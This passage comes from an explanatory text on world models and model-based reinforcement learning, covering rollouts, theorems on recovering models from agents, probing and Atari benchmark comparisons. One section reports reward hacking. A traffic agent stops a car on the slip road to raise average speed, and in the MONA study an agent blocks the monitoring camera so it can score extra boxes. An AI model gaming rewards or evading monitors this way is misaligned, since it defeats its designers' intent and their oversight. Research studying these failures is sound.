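The agent can penalize uncertainty by subtracting a multiple of the models' disagreement from each plan's predicted value. Suppose a robot can take a familiar route with a predicted value of 0.729 and a disagreement of 0.01, or an unfamiliar one with a predicted value of 0.9 and a disagreement of 0.3. If the multiplier is 1, the scores are 0.719 and 0.6, and the robot takes the familiar route. If the multiplier is 0.5, the scores are 0.724 and 0.75, and it takes the unfamiliar one. The builder has to choose the multiplier, and the data may be of little help.

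A large penalty defeats Holland's purpose, because the actions it rules out are mostly the untried ones. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a choice between two slot-machine arms. The agent's records cover only the first arm, which pays out half the time, and its ensemble's uncertainty is about ten times as high for the second. With a large enough penalty, the agent pulls the first arm 100 times out of 100, even if the second would pay out 90 per cent of the time. An agent without the penalty can try the second arm a few times and then settle on the better one. If the second arm is worse, the agent gets slightly fewer payouts because of those tries.

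Trying an action on the slot machine risks little, but a delivery robot that tests an open stairwell can't choose the better option afterwards. Penalizing uncertain actions therefore makes more sense where mistakes are serious.

In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) reduced both the compounding and the exploitation of model errors by using the model for only a few steps at a time. Their method, MBPO, builds on Dyna and replaces a few long rollouts with many short ones. Each rollout starts from a state the agent has visited in the real environment, and a policy is trained on the simulated results.

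On the simulated ant, a four-legged walker, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after three million. On the hopper, the one-legged robot, MBPO did best when the rollouts grew from one step to 15 during training. One-step rollouts still gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse results, and with 500-step rollouts the model was too inaccurate for the agent to learn effectively.

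The researchers then checked for exploitation by comparing the trained hopper policy's rewards in the model with its rewards in the real task, which here was the physics simulator. The two were closely related. Across all their tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real rewards, whereas exploitation would lead it to overestimate them.

Their theory was less encouraging than their experiments. Taken literally, their first bound for short rollouts is best at a length of zero, which means not using the model at all. They could justify using it only after they measured how well their models generalised to new policies and found that they did so better than the bound assumed.

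Another disadvantage of short rollouts is that the agent has to rely on its evaluator for everything after the last simulated step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the evaluator's estimate has a weight of 0.95 after five steps and less than 0.01 after 500. If the evaluator is worse than the model, a longer rollout can therefore be more accurate. Ni and colleagues found that this was often true for agents that learn from fixed records. Their agents typically used rollouts of 64 to 512 steps, and versions with short rollouts failed because they badly overestimated values.

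Ni and colleagues made this work by stopping a rollout when the ensemble's disagreement passed a threshold. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) had already adapted MBPO's rollouts to where the model seemed reliable. Ni and colleagues' version matched the leading cautious methods overall on 33 datasets and got the best results so far on seven. A builder should therefore measure and compare the errors of the model and the evaluator rather than fix a rollout length, such as five or 15 steps, in advance.

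### Evaluators that reward the wrong thing

Better models and more careful planning don't help if the evaluator rewards something other than the mission. They can make the result worse, because the agent becomes better at getting whatever the evaluator rewards.

Suppose the delivery robot looks three actions ahead and has no learned values. From cell 35, it can't foresee reaching the storeroom, so its builder adds a reward of 0.2 for opening any door. The robot now goes south and presses the switch to earn the reward. It can then foresee reaching the storeroom, and goes there.

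With a faster computer, the robot can look four actions ahead. After it opens the door from cell 45, going north and east is worth 0.9. Closing the door, opening it again and then going north and east is worth 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.9³ × 1 = 0.909, so the robot closes the door. On its next turn it opens the door, then makes the same comparison and closes the door again. It never delivers anything, although its model is perfect and it looks further ahead than before.

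A bonus of 0.1 would have been harmless. The builder could have found the fault by simulating whole errands with the longer lookahead, but not by testing the old robot.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this effect in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built four simulated environments, gave agents rewards that differed from the intended ones, and varied the agents' abilities, for example by changing the size of their networks or the noise in their observations. More capable agents often earned more of the reward they were trained on and less of the intended one. Sometimes the intended reward fell sharply once ability passed a threshold.

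In one environment, the agent controlled some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars into the traffic. An agent with a larger network stopped a car on the slip road, blocking those behind it. The motorway traffic then moved fast enough to raise the average speed, even though the cars on the slip road stayed still.

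These agents learned policies by trial and error and did not plan with a world model. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues, 2025) isolated the role of foresight. In one experiment, an agent earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole, although the designers wanted only one box there. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. An agent trained in the ordinary way learned to block the camera with one box and then push in others. Like the delivery robot's step south, blocking the camera earned no immediate reward but made later rewards possible. When the researchers trained an agent to consider only the reward for its next action and an overseer's approval of that action, it pushed in one box as intended.

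### Checking plans before acting

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a separate world model to check an AI system's plans before the system carries them out. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that, according to the model, the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it does. The system that proposes the plans can be opaque, such as a neural network, because the guarantee depends on the check.

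*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related design, the Scientist AI. It would have no goals of its own, but would generate theories to explain its data and use them to answer questions with probabilities. It could serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another system's proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high. Much like an ensemble with a penalty for uncertainty, it would take several plausible theories into account, so it could recognise that an action might be dangerous even if the most likely theory predicted no harm.

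The main objection is that a proof about a model guarantees nothing about the world unless the model is right. A verifier could prove from the floor plan that the delivery robot will never enter the stairwell, but the robot might still fall if builders had moved the stairs. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that nobody can expect models and measurements good enough for strong guarantees about complicated physical settings, especially those involving people. The objection is much weaker for a machine in a closed cell, because engineers know its mechanics well and can bound them.

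A builder can reduce the problem by using a conservative model that predicts a range of outcomes, and by switching to a safe fallback whenever observations fall outside that range. For the robot, stopping would usually be enough. The fallback doesn't work if a system has no safe way to stop, or if the harm appears only after the action.

A planner that searches through many plans can also find harmful ones that the checker wrongly approves. Suppose a checker wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and a planner submits 1,000 different harmful plans because they score well. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one is approved is about 63 per cent. The builder can lower this chance by limiting how many plans the planner may submit for each errand, and by stopping the robot for inspection after several rejections.

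## Checking whether an agent given no model has learned one

A robot that learns by trial and error, or by copying people, may learn the information a world model would hold, even if nobody gave it a model or trained it to make predictions. Brooks thought robots could behave intelligently without a world model. A builder can check whether a particular robot has learned one by studying its choices or the activity inside its network.

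Some agents' choices are enough to show that they have learned a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent does nearly as well as possible on a wide range of multi-step goals, anyone who can give it goals and watch what it does can work out an approximate transition function.

### Goals, depth and failure rate

The agent in the theorem is a policy that takes as input a goal and everything that has happened so far. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, called sub-goals, and its *depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals. "Go to cell 45, then cell 12, then cell 80" has a depth of three, however many moves it takes. A goal can also include alternatives, and its depth is then that of the deepest one.

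The *failure rate*, δ, limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem requires the same limit to hold for every goal up to depth n.

It also requires a simple world, with a finite number of states and transition probabilities that never change. The agent must see the whole state and be able to get from any state to any other. This excludes accidents that nobody can undo, such as falling down a stairwell, and therefore much of what makes Holland's world hostile.

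### Reading the odds from a robot's choices

Suppose the switch for door 7 has become unreliable, and a press opens the closed door only 70 per cent of the time. We don't know this figure, but we want to find out whether the robot's policy reflects it. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways:

- Move north first, then press the switch ten times with the door closed, and have the door open at most k times.
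- Move south first, then do the same, and have the door open more than k times.

Whenever the door opens, the robot has to close it before the next attempt. The first move only commits the robot to one of the two bets and does not affect the switch.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | South |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | South |
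| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | North |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | North |

We start with k = 0 and raise it until the robot changes its first move. The best possible robot changes at k = 7, and the method estimates the probability as (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65. More attempts would give a finer estimate. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for pressing the switch and one for the required result, and the first move adds one more, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21.

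A less competent robot gives a less precise estimate. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may choose the worse bet whenever that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could then change at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. With a failure rate of 0.1, it has to change at 7, which gives 0.65.

To recover the whole transition function, we would have to repeat this for every combination of state, action and next state. The delivery robot has about 840 billion combinations, so we could only check selected parts of its knowledge, such as what the 12 switches do.

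### How accurate the recovered model is

If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 at a depth of 51 and 0.033 at a depth of 501. Even with δ = 0.9, the error is at most 0.1 at a depth of 501. So an agent that achieves goals this deep only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must still have learned the probability fairly accurately.

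When an action's effect is certain, the error bound is zero. An agent with a failure rate below 1 never bets on an impossible outcome if the other bet can succeed, so its choices identify the effect exactly.

Rare effects are harder to recover. If P is 0.01, the error at a depth of 51 can be as large as 0.021, so the recovered model may leave the effect out. Richens and colleagues suggest using recovered models to check whether an agent's plans are safe, but if the model leaves out an accident that happens one time in a hundred, the check could miss a dangerous plan.

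Greater depth usually helps less than the formula suggests, because agents tend to fail more often on deeper goals. Suppose that each additional sub-goal reduces an agent's chance of success, relative to the best possible agent's, by 1 per cent. For P = 0.5, the bound is about 0.13 at a depth of 51, 0.12 at 101 and 0.39 at 501. Beyond a depth of about 100, the agent fails so often that deeper goals weaken the guarantee.

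*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the present state. If such an agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, there is a goal deep enough that the agent fails at it more often than that.

They therefore certify one transition at a time, because a robot may know the switch for door 7 very well and almost nothing about the far side of the building. They offer the agent bets about a transition and certify the transition if its true probability lies within the range the agent's choices imply. This requires knowing the true probability or having a good estimate of it, so the method is more useful for auditing an agent in a simulator than for discovering how an unfamiliar world works.

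In one test, Lu and colleagues used a maze with 625 states. They placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent took nearly optimal routes to the key and the door, but often got stuck in loops when its task involved the pen and paper.

### Testing the recovery method

Richens and colleagues tried their approach in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible results. The agents learned from records of random actions that were between 500 and 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length.

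The researchers used a simpler version of the bets, comparing a run of successes with a run of failures. If a switch works 70 per cent of the time, for example, ten successes in a row are about as likely as three failures in a row (0.028 and 0.027). If an agent changes its bet near this point, the researchers can infer that the probability is about 0.7.

With the deepest goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.031 for those with 10,000. The theorem didn't guarantee any accuracy for these agents, because at every depth they failed completely on some goals, which made δ equal to 1. But their average failure rate was low on many goals, and the average error still fell at about the rate the theorem predicts for agents that meet its conditions.

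*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) helps explain why. Nayebi proved a similar theorem that limits only the average failure rate over a set of bets, so a few complete failures do little harm. His bound on the average error has one part that shrinks as the number of attempts grows and another, proportional to the average failure rate, that deeper goals can't remove.

Each agent in the experiment estimated the transition probabilities from its records and planned with them, so the experiment did not test whether an agent given no model learns one. The recovery method had no access to these estimates, so the result shows that the method can recover a model from an agent's behaviour when the agent has one. Lu and colleagues' agents also planned with learned models.

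The remaining error probably came mostly from the agents' limited experience. An agent with 10,000 steps had tried each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives an average error of about 0.03, which is close to the error in the recovered models.

### Goals that can be achieved without a model

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no model if all its goals concern the next step. Suppose two switches work the same door, and a robot that wants the door open at the next step always presses the left one. The left switch must work at least as often as the right, but they could work 90 and 80 per cent of the time, or 20 and 10. The robot only has to know which switch is better. In general, even perfect choices of this kind can't be used to narrow down the probability of any single transition.

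Neither theorem covers the delivery robot's ordinary errands. Reaching the storeroom takes several moves, but it is a single sub-goal, and the recovery theorem applies only to depths greater than 1. Success on such errands also shows little, because the theorem's goals have no deadlines. A robot that wandered at random would eventually reach every accessible cell without knowing anything about the building.

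The agent in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) doesn't have to be quick either. It can achieve the goals in the proof by choosing the right bet and then moving at random until it has made enough attempts. The theorem therefore guarantees only the knowledge the agent shows in its choice of bets. Cifuentes notes that the result might no longer hold if agents also had to be quick.

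This makes the theorem less surprising. The theorem assumes that an agent bets well on how often each transition happens, and concludes that the agent has information about those frequencies. Richens and colleagues could reply that ordinary missions involve similar bets. In their example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer, and the better choice depends on how likely each is to succeed. A delivery robot with a deadline may have to choose between an unreliable door and a longer route. But missions like these test only what the agent knows about the few transitions that affect the choice. As Nayebi points out, no theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions that its goals never test.

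An agent that passes the test may still be unable to simulate anything. The theorem applies to any policy, including a table written by a programmer. If the table gave the right first move for every bet about door 7, we could recover the switch's reliability from it, but the table would contain no steps for predicting what pressing the switch does. Richens and colleagues accept that they have shown only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

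The policy may also lack some causal information, because an agent needs less knowledge to pursue new goals than to adapt to a changed environment, which is the case Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem covers. If a lamp and a door always change in the same step, an agent may be able to achieve every goal without knowing which one controls the other.

### Agents that cannot see everything

Real robots rarely see the whole state, and many learned policies choose partly at random. Cifuentes extended the theorem to both cases. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires a failure rate below 0.5, because an agent can always do at least half as well as the best possible agent by tossing a coin between the two bets, and nobody can infer the odds from choices made that way.

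The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states. The agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent in a world where all states look the same would not need to know any transition probabilities.

Cifuentes also proved that much simpler goals are enough. The original proof uses goals with an enormous number of alternatives, one for every order in which the successes and failures could occur. His proof uses goals that offer only two sequences at a time, much like the bets in the experiment.

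Nayebi approached hidden states differently, asking what the agent must remember. If two past experiences call for clearly different predictions, and the agent's goals test those predictions, an agent that does well has to keep the experiences distinct in its memory. For example, a delivery robot that can't see door 7 from the far side of the building would have to remember whether it had left the door open. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also examines the agent's memory rather than its policy.

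### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made a similar claim in their 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything, such as a thermostat, that keeps some part of the world as it should be. The title became influential in control theory and cognitive science, but it is a stronger claim than the one they proved.

According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby proved that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. They interpreted this set of responses as a model. But the response can be the same in every state. If the delivery robot's only task is to keep door 7 closed, and the door is already closed, the robot can succeed by never pressing anything, and we would learn nothing about the building from its behaviour.

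*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) also points out that the original theorem covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", rather than every good regulator. The paper offers a replacement that covers them all, but its conclusion is much weaker, because the model may be trivial and whether a system has one depends partly on how an observer chooses to describe it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the original theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

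Richens and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring success at many different goals. The robot that never presses anything fails when its goal is to open the door.

### Looking inside the network

Behaviour reveals only the knowledge that an agent acts on. A robot with an accurate model and a poor planner might fail most of the bets, and we would wrongly conclude that it knew little. Researchers with access to the robot's network can look for the knowledge directly, using a method called probing.

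Researchers record the network's internal activity in many situations, then train a second, usually much simpler network, called a probe, to predict some fact from that activity, such as whether door 7 is open. If the probe predicts correctly in new situations, the activity contains information about that fact.

However, the probe may have computed the door's state itself, at least in part. If the activity only recorded every press the robot had made, a powerful probe could learn to infer the door's state from whether the number of presses was odd or even. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, and often compare the results with those from an untrained network.

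A successful probe also does not show whether the agent uses the information. To test this, researchers change the activity to what it would be if the door were open, and check whether the robot then acts as though it were. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this in *Emergent World Representations*, with a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's activity, and when they altered the activity to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match.

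Richens and colleagues warn that such tests risk circular reasoning, because an agent that responds correctly to every change of this kind must already have a causal model. This circularity would be a serious flaw in a proof that assumed correct responses, but it matters less in an experiment, where the agent may fail to respond correctly.

The Othello result concerns the present state of the board, but a world model must also predict what actions will do. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) came closer to showing this in an agent that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error, without an explicit model. Simple probes could predict from the agent's internal activity which squares it would later step on and which way it would push the boxes. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a different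 route, the agent often took that route.

This is good evidence that an agent can learn to plan without a designer giving it a model or a planning procedure. But the evidence comes from one game and one type of network. That type of network repeats its calculations several times before each move, which probably makes planning easier to learn.

Probing can also show what kind of model a network has learned, as it did when Liu and colleagues compared their two orbit-predicting networks.

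### Models built in and models acquired

These results change the choice that Holland described. A robot with one fixed mission can still learn the value of each action without learning to predict the action's effects. The storeroom table contains values for a single errand, and nobody could reconstruct the building from it.

The options become more similar as the range of goals grows. In a world that meets the theorem's conditions, an agent that learns to do well on enough multi-step goals has also learned the information in the transition function, whatever its designer intended. If a programmer instead wrote good responses to all those goals, which is Holland's first option, the finished program would contain that information too. The builder of such an agent therefore chooses between building in a model and letting the agent acquire one while learning something else.

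In *General agents need world models*, the poster for their paper, Richens, Abel and colleagues sum up one consequence of their theorem as "No model-free path to AGI". This is misleading if "model-free" describes how an agent learns. The theorem shows that if trial and error produces a general agent, that agent will also have learned how its world works, not that trial and error will fail to produce one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says more cautiously that such agents "may benefit" from learning predictive models.

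An explicit model is easy to correct after someone rewires a switch, and the builder can run it to see which routes are affected. If the same knowledge is spread through a network's weights, the builder will probably have to retrain the robot, then use bets or probes to check that it has learned the change.

A model the robot acquires in training need only cover what the training goals tested, which saves effort if those goals resemble its later missions. But if the builder left out an explicit model because the relevant part of the world was too hard to predict, that difficulty remains. Richens and colleagues argue that an agent can't be reliable across a wide range of long tasks in a world it can't learn to predict, however it learns.

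## Comparing agents with and without a learned model

A builder can test whether an explicit model helps with particular tasks by comparing an agent that uses a learned model with one that doesn't on those tasks. This is more direct than relying on a theorem about agents with many goals, which doesn't settle the question. Researchers have made many of these comparisons, mostly on video games, and the results depend heavily on what the two agents have in common.

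### What a fair comparison holds equal

Suppose the builder tries out two delivery robots for a month. One learns a floor plan and a list of switches and plans with them, while the other uses Q-learning. The planning robot completes more deliveries. Before giving the model the credit, the builder should check four things:

1. Experience. Both robots should have taken the same number of real actions.
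2. Computing. The planning robot may have spent hours on simulated trips. The other robot could have spent those hours relearning from its stored records.
3. Tuning. Every learning method has settings, such as the learning rate. If engineers spent a year adjusting one robot and an afternoon adjusting the other, the contest partly measures their effort.
4. Prior data. A robot may start with the architect's plan, or with a network that has already learned from video. When V-JEPA 2 beat Octo at handling cups, for example, the two had learned from very different recordings.

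Equalising all four isn't always sensible. A model is supposed to reduce the real experience an agent needs by using more computing, so a comparison with equal experience and unequal computing can still be useful if the researchers report how much computing each side used. Comparing two learning agents also can't show that either is better than an ordinary program, as the hand-written driving planners demonstrated.

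### Two hours of Atari

The best-known contest limits experience. In the Atari 100k benchmark, an agent learns each of 26 video games from 100,000 actions. The game repeats each action for four frames, so this comes to 111 minutes of play, about as much practice as a professional games tester had before setting the human scores. Researchers put the games on a common scale:

normalised score = (agent's score − random play) / (human score − random play)

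Random play therefore scores 0 and the tester scores 1. The average over all games can be misleading because agents do extremely well at a few of them. In Breakout, random play earned 1.7 points, the tester earned 30.5, and one agent earned 414.1, a normalised score of 14.3. That game alone adds 0.55 to the agent's average over 26 games. So researchers also report the median and the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of all runs.

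| Agent | Plans or practises in a learned model | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | Yes | 0.443 | 0.144 | not given |
| Data-Efficient Rainbow (2019) | No | 0.350 | 0.189 | 0.183 |
| MuZero, with this little experience | Yes | 0.562 | 0.227 | not given |
| SPR (2020) | No | 0.616 | 0.396 | 0.337 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | Yes | 1.945 | 1.116 | 1.020 |
| BBF (2023) | No | 2.247 | 0.917 | 1.045 |
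| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | Yes | 2.428 | 1.286 | not given |

The figures for SimPLe, MuZero and EfficientZero V2 come from *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), and the others come from *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023).

SimPLe learned to predict the next frames of a game and trained its policy on the predictions. It did much better than the standard model-free agents of the time, but engineers had tuned those agents for games with plentiful data. Van Hasselt and colleagues soon changed the settings of one of them, Rainbow, so that it learned from its stored records after every action instead of every fourth. Their Data-Efficient Rainbow had a higher median score across games than SimPLe, though a lower mean. Much of SimPLe's apparent advantage in learning from little experience therefore came from how the model-free agents had been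 tuned.

EfficientZero provided stronger evidence for the value of models. It is a version of MuZero, which chooses moves by searching ahead in a learned model. With only two hours of play, the original MuZero did slightly worse than SPR, which doesn't search at all, so having a model was not enough. MuZero's model learns from rewards, values and policies, and two hours of play contain little information about these. In EfficientZero, the model is also trained so that the hidden state it predicts after each action matches the one the network computes from the actual next screen. The model therefore learns from every step, even when there is no reward.

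Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, reported that EfficientZero was the first agent to outperform the human tester on both mean and median score after two hours of play. DQN, a 2015 Q-learning agent that uses a neural network, got broadly similar results on these games (a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.959), but after 500 times as much play.

### How BBF caught up

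BBF, short for "Bigger, Better, Faster", uses a form of Q-learning and matched EfficientZero's learning speed without searching ahead or practising on simulated experience. Until then, it had seemed that only an agent with a model could learn this fast.

BBF learns more from each recorded step. It has a much larger network than earlier Q-learning agents and makes eight updates for every action, where DQN made one for every four. A large network that learns so often from so little data tends to overfit its early experience, so BBF resets part of what it has learned every 40,000 updates. It moves its early layers halfway towards random values and resets its last layers completely. It keeps its stored records, so the network can quickly relearn from them. After each reset, the agent gradually shifts from rough, fast value estimates that add up ten steps of recorded reward to more accurate ones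 that add up three.

On the interquartile mean, BBF scored 1.045 and EfficientZero 1.020. BBF also had the higher mean, but EfficientZero had the higher median and beat the human tester in 14 games, against 12 for BBF. Schwarzer and colleagues ran BBF 50 times on each game, while EfficientZero's results come from three runs, so the two performed about equally well. EfficientZero used far more hardware, training for about 8.5 hours on four graphics processors (GPUs) and 512 processor cores, while BBF trained for ten hours on half a GPU and a single core.

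BBF shows that an agent can learn Atari games from two hours of play without planning with a model, but learning to predict still helped it. BBF inherited from SPR a training task in which the network predicts its own later hidden states, and it did substantially worse when Schwarzer and colleagues removed this task. They describe the task as extremely similar to EfficientZero's additional signal. Learning to make these short-range predictions improves the network's internal description of the screen, but BBF doesn't use the predictions to choose its actions.

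However, *Reinforcement Learning* ranks the prediction task only sixth in importance among BBF's techniques. The larger network ranks first, the more frequent updates second and the resets third.

Tuning could also have helped BBF, because its designers developed it on the same 26 games. To check, they tested it on 29 other, harder Atari games. BBF still roughly matched DQN with 500 times less play, and most of its techniques helped even more than on the original games.

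### Atari results since BBF

Planning agents regained the lead with EfficientZero V2. It has a higher mean and median score than BBF and scored higher in 16 of the 26 games, with a smaller network and fewer updates per action. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the learned model and an improved search. Because the value stored with an old record reflects how the agent played at the time, they also had the agent recalculate it by searching ahead with its current model and policy. Early in training, when the model is still poor, the agent relies on recorded rewards instead.

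BBF's lead in the other ten games was sometimes large. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, EfficientZero V2 scored 0 and BBF scored 25.5, close to the human's 29.6. The agent earns nothing until it completes a crossing, and a planner can't search for a reward that has never appeared in its model's training data.

Model-free agents can also improve by using more computing. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five BBF networks together and averaged their value estimates, which reduces the noise in each update. With two updates per action, the interquartile mean rose from 0.84 for ordinary BBF to 0.96, but training took about eight times as much GPU time. A single network of about the same total size took 14 times as much and scored 0.72. BBF had already reached 1.045 with eight updates per action, but Feigenbaum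 and colleagues expect their version to improve with more updates too.

Other recent agents score much lower than EfficientZero V2, although some are more general. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a score of 1.10 for an agent that uses one world model for all 26 games, and 1.14 for STORM, an earlier world-model agent. An agent that plans has the highest scores on this benchmark, but its lead over the best model-free agent is modest, and choices unrelated to planning have changed scores by more than that lead.

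### DreamerV3 and tasks without special tuning

A builder with little time for tuning may care more about whether a method works without adjustment than about its best possible score. DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is the strongest evidence for a learned model in this situation. They used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, three-dimensional mazes and Minecraft, and DreamerV3 generally did better than methods designed or tuned for one kind of task. Each run used one GPU.

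In the mazes, DreamerV3 outperformed the model-free agents IMPALA and R2D2+ using a tenth as much experience. On ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, it only matched PPG, a model-free method tuned for those games. DreamerV3 also learned to find diamonds in Minecraft by playing, without human recordings like the ones Dreamer 4 later used.

Comparisons by other researchers had more mixed results. Wang and colleagues tested several methods on simulated robots, using between 50,000 and 200,000 interactions. In 20 tasks, the methods received the positions and speeds of the robot's parts, and in another 20 they received only camera images. The average scores below are out of a possible 1,000.

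| Method | Uses a learned model | Positions and speeds | Camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 552 | not tested |
| CURL | No | not tested | 437 |
| DrQ-v2 | No | not tested | 410 |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | 517 | 499 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 741 | not tested |
| EfficientZero V2 | Yes | 723 | 726 |

DreamerV3 did slightly worse than SAC, a standard model-free method, when given positions and speeds, but it beat both specialised model-free methods when given images. One likely reason is that an agent that sees only images must first work out where everything is, and learning to predict helps with that. Both methods that plan at decision time did much better than SAC, so a model can also help when the agent already has a good description of its state.

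TD-MPC2 predicts 9,216 future states when it plans, and EfficientZero V2 predicts 32. The table comes from the team that designed EfficientZero V2, who had more reason to tune their own method than the others, but the results for TD-MPC2, which they did not design, support the same conclusion.

On Atari with 100,000 actions, DreamerV3 scores higher than two general-purpose model-free Q-learning methods, MR.Q and NASDAQ, but lower than BBF, a model-free method that specialists designed and tuned for Atari. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports mean scores of 1.25 for DreamerV3, 0.91 for MR.Q, 0.93 for NASDAQ and 2.25 for BBF.

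With more experience, DreamerV3 also does well against older general methods. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) compares agents after ten million frames. DreamerV3 beat Rainbow in eight of nine games from Alien to Berzerk, and it beat the paper's own method, ULD, in seven. ULD uses the predictive training of model-based methods but doesn't plan.

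### Long tasks without a model

Planning should matter most when reward comes only after a long series of correct actions. Lintunen and Machado (2026) tested this in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, using ten Atari games where agents have made especially slow progress. Their model-free agent, Wayfarer, learns "options", skills that last for many steps, such as crossing a room or climbing down a ladder. It can then choose a whole skill as if it were a single action.

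Wayfarer finds its skills without using the game's reward. It learns which features of the screen change slowly during play. A slow feature often distinguishes parts of the game that are hard to travel between, such as two distant rooms. Wayfarer therefore trains one skill to increase the feature and another to decrease it. In Private Eye, one such skill led the detective to an important object. Reaching that object by choosing one action at a time takes about 600 correct decisions.

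After 200 million frames per game, Wayfarer roughly matched DreamerV3. DreamerV3 had the higher mean, largely because of an exceptional score in Beam Rider. Wayfarer did better in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two of the hardest games to explore. No agent achieved a positive score in Pitfall!. The two agents' experience wasn't quite equal, because DreamerV3 played several copies of the game at once and Wayfarer played only one. DreamerV3's results came from four published runs per game.

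An agent can therefore shorten a long task by learning bigger actions instead of predicting a series of small ones. It can also do both, and Lintunen and Machado suggest planning with the learned skills as a next step. For the delivery robot, a model that predicts the result of "go to the switch for door 7" would need far fewer steps per rollout than one that predicts each move between cells.

Wayfarer also learns something about the effects of its actions. It practises looking at two screens a few moments apart and guessing the first action it took between them. This is meant to base its skills on things it can control, rather than on traffic or a countdown clock. Like BBF, it uses what it learns to describe the screen and doesn't simulate anything.

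### Strong agents with weak models

When an agent with a model does well, that does not necessarily mean the model is accurate. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested this with five agents that learn a model and improve their policies on simulated experience. After training each agent, they froze its model, trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside it, and let that policy play the real game. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

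| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

In Pong, four of the five original policies were excellent, but none of the new ones could win. The new policies also did worse than the originals in most of the 26 Atari 100k games: 23 for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. The researchers trained each original agent only once, so another run could change individual figures, but the pattern is too consistent to be an accident.

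When a separately trained Pong player chose the actions inside each model, balls vanished, changed direction for no reason or passed through paddles. The simulated games looked normal when the original policies chose the actions. A video of an agent playing well inside its own model is therefore poor evidence that the model can predict the effects of other actions.

During ordinary training, the agent keeps playing the real game, which helps correct the model errors its policy exploits, so the model only has to be useful for small changes to the current policy. A new policy starts with different actions and gets no such corrections. When Lu and colleagues froze models partway through training and let the original policies continue learning, DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse but Simulus didn't, so the lack of corrections explains only part of the problem.

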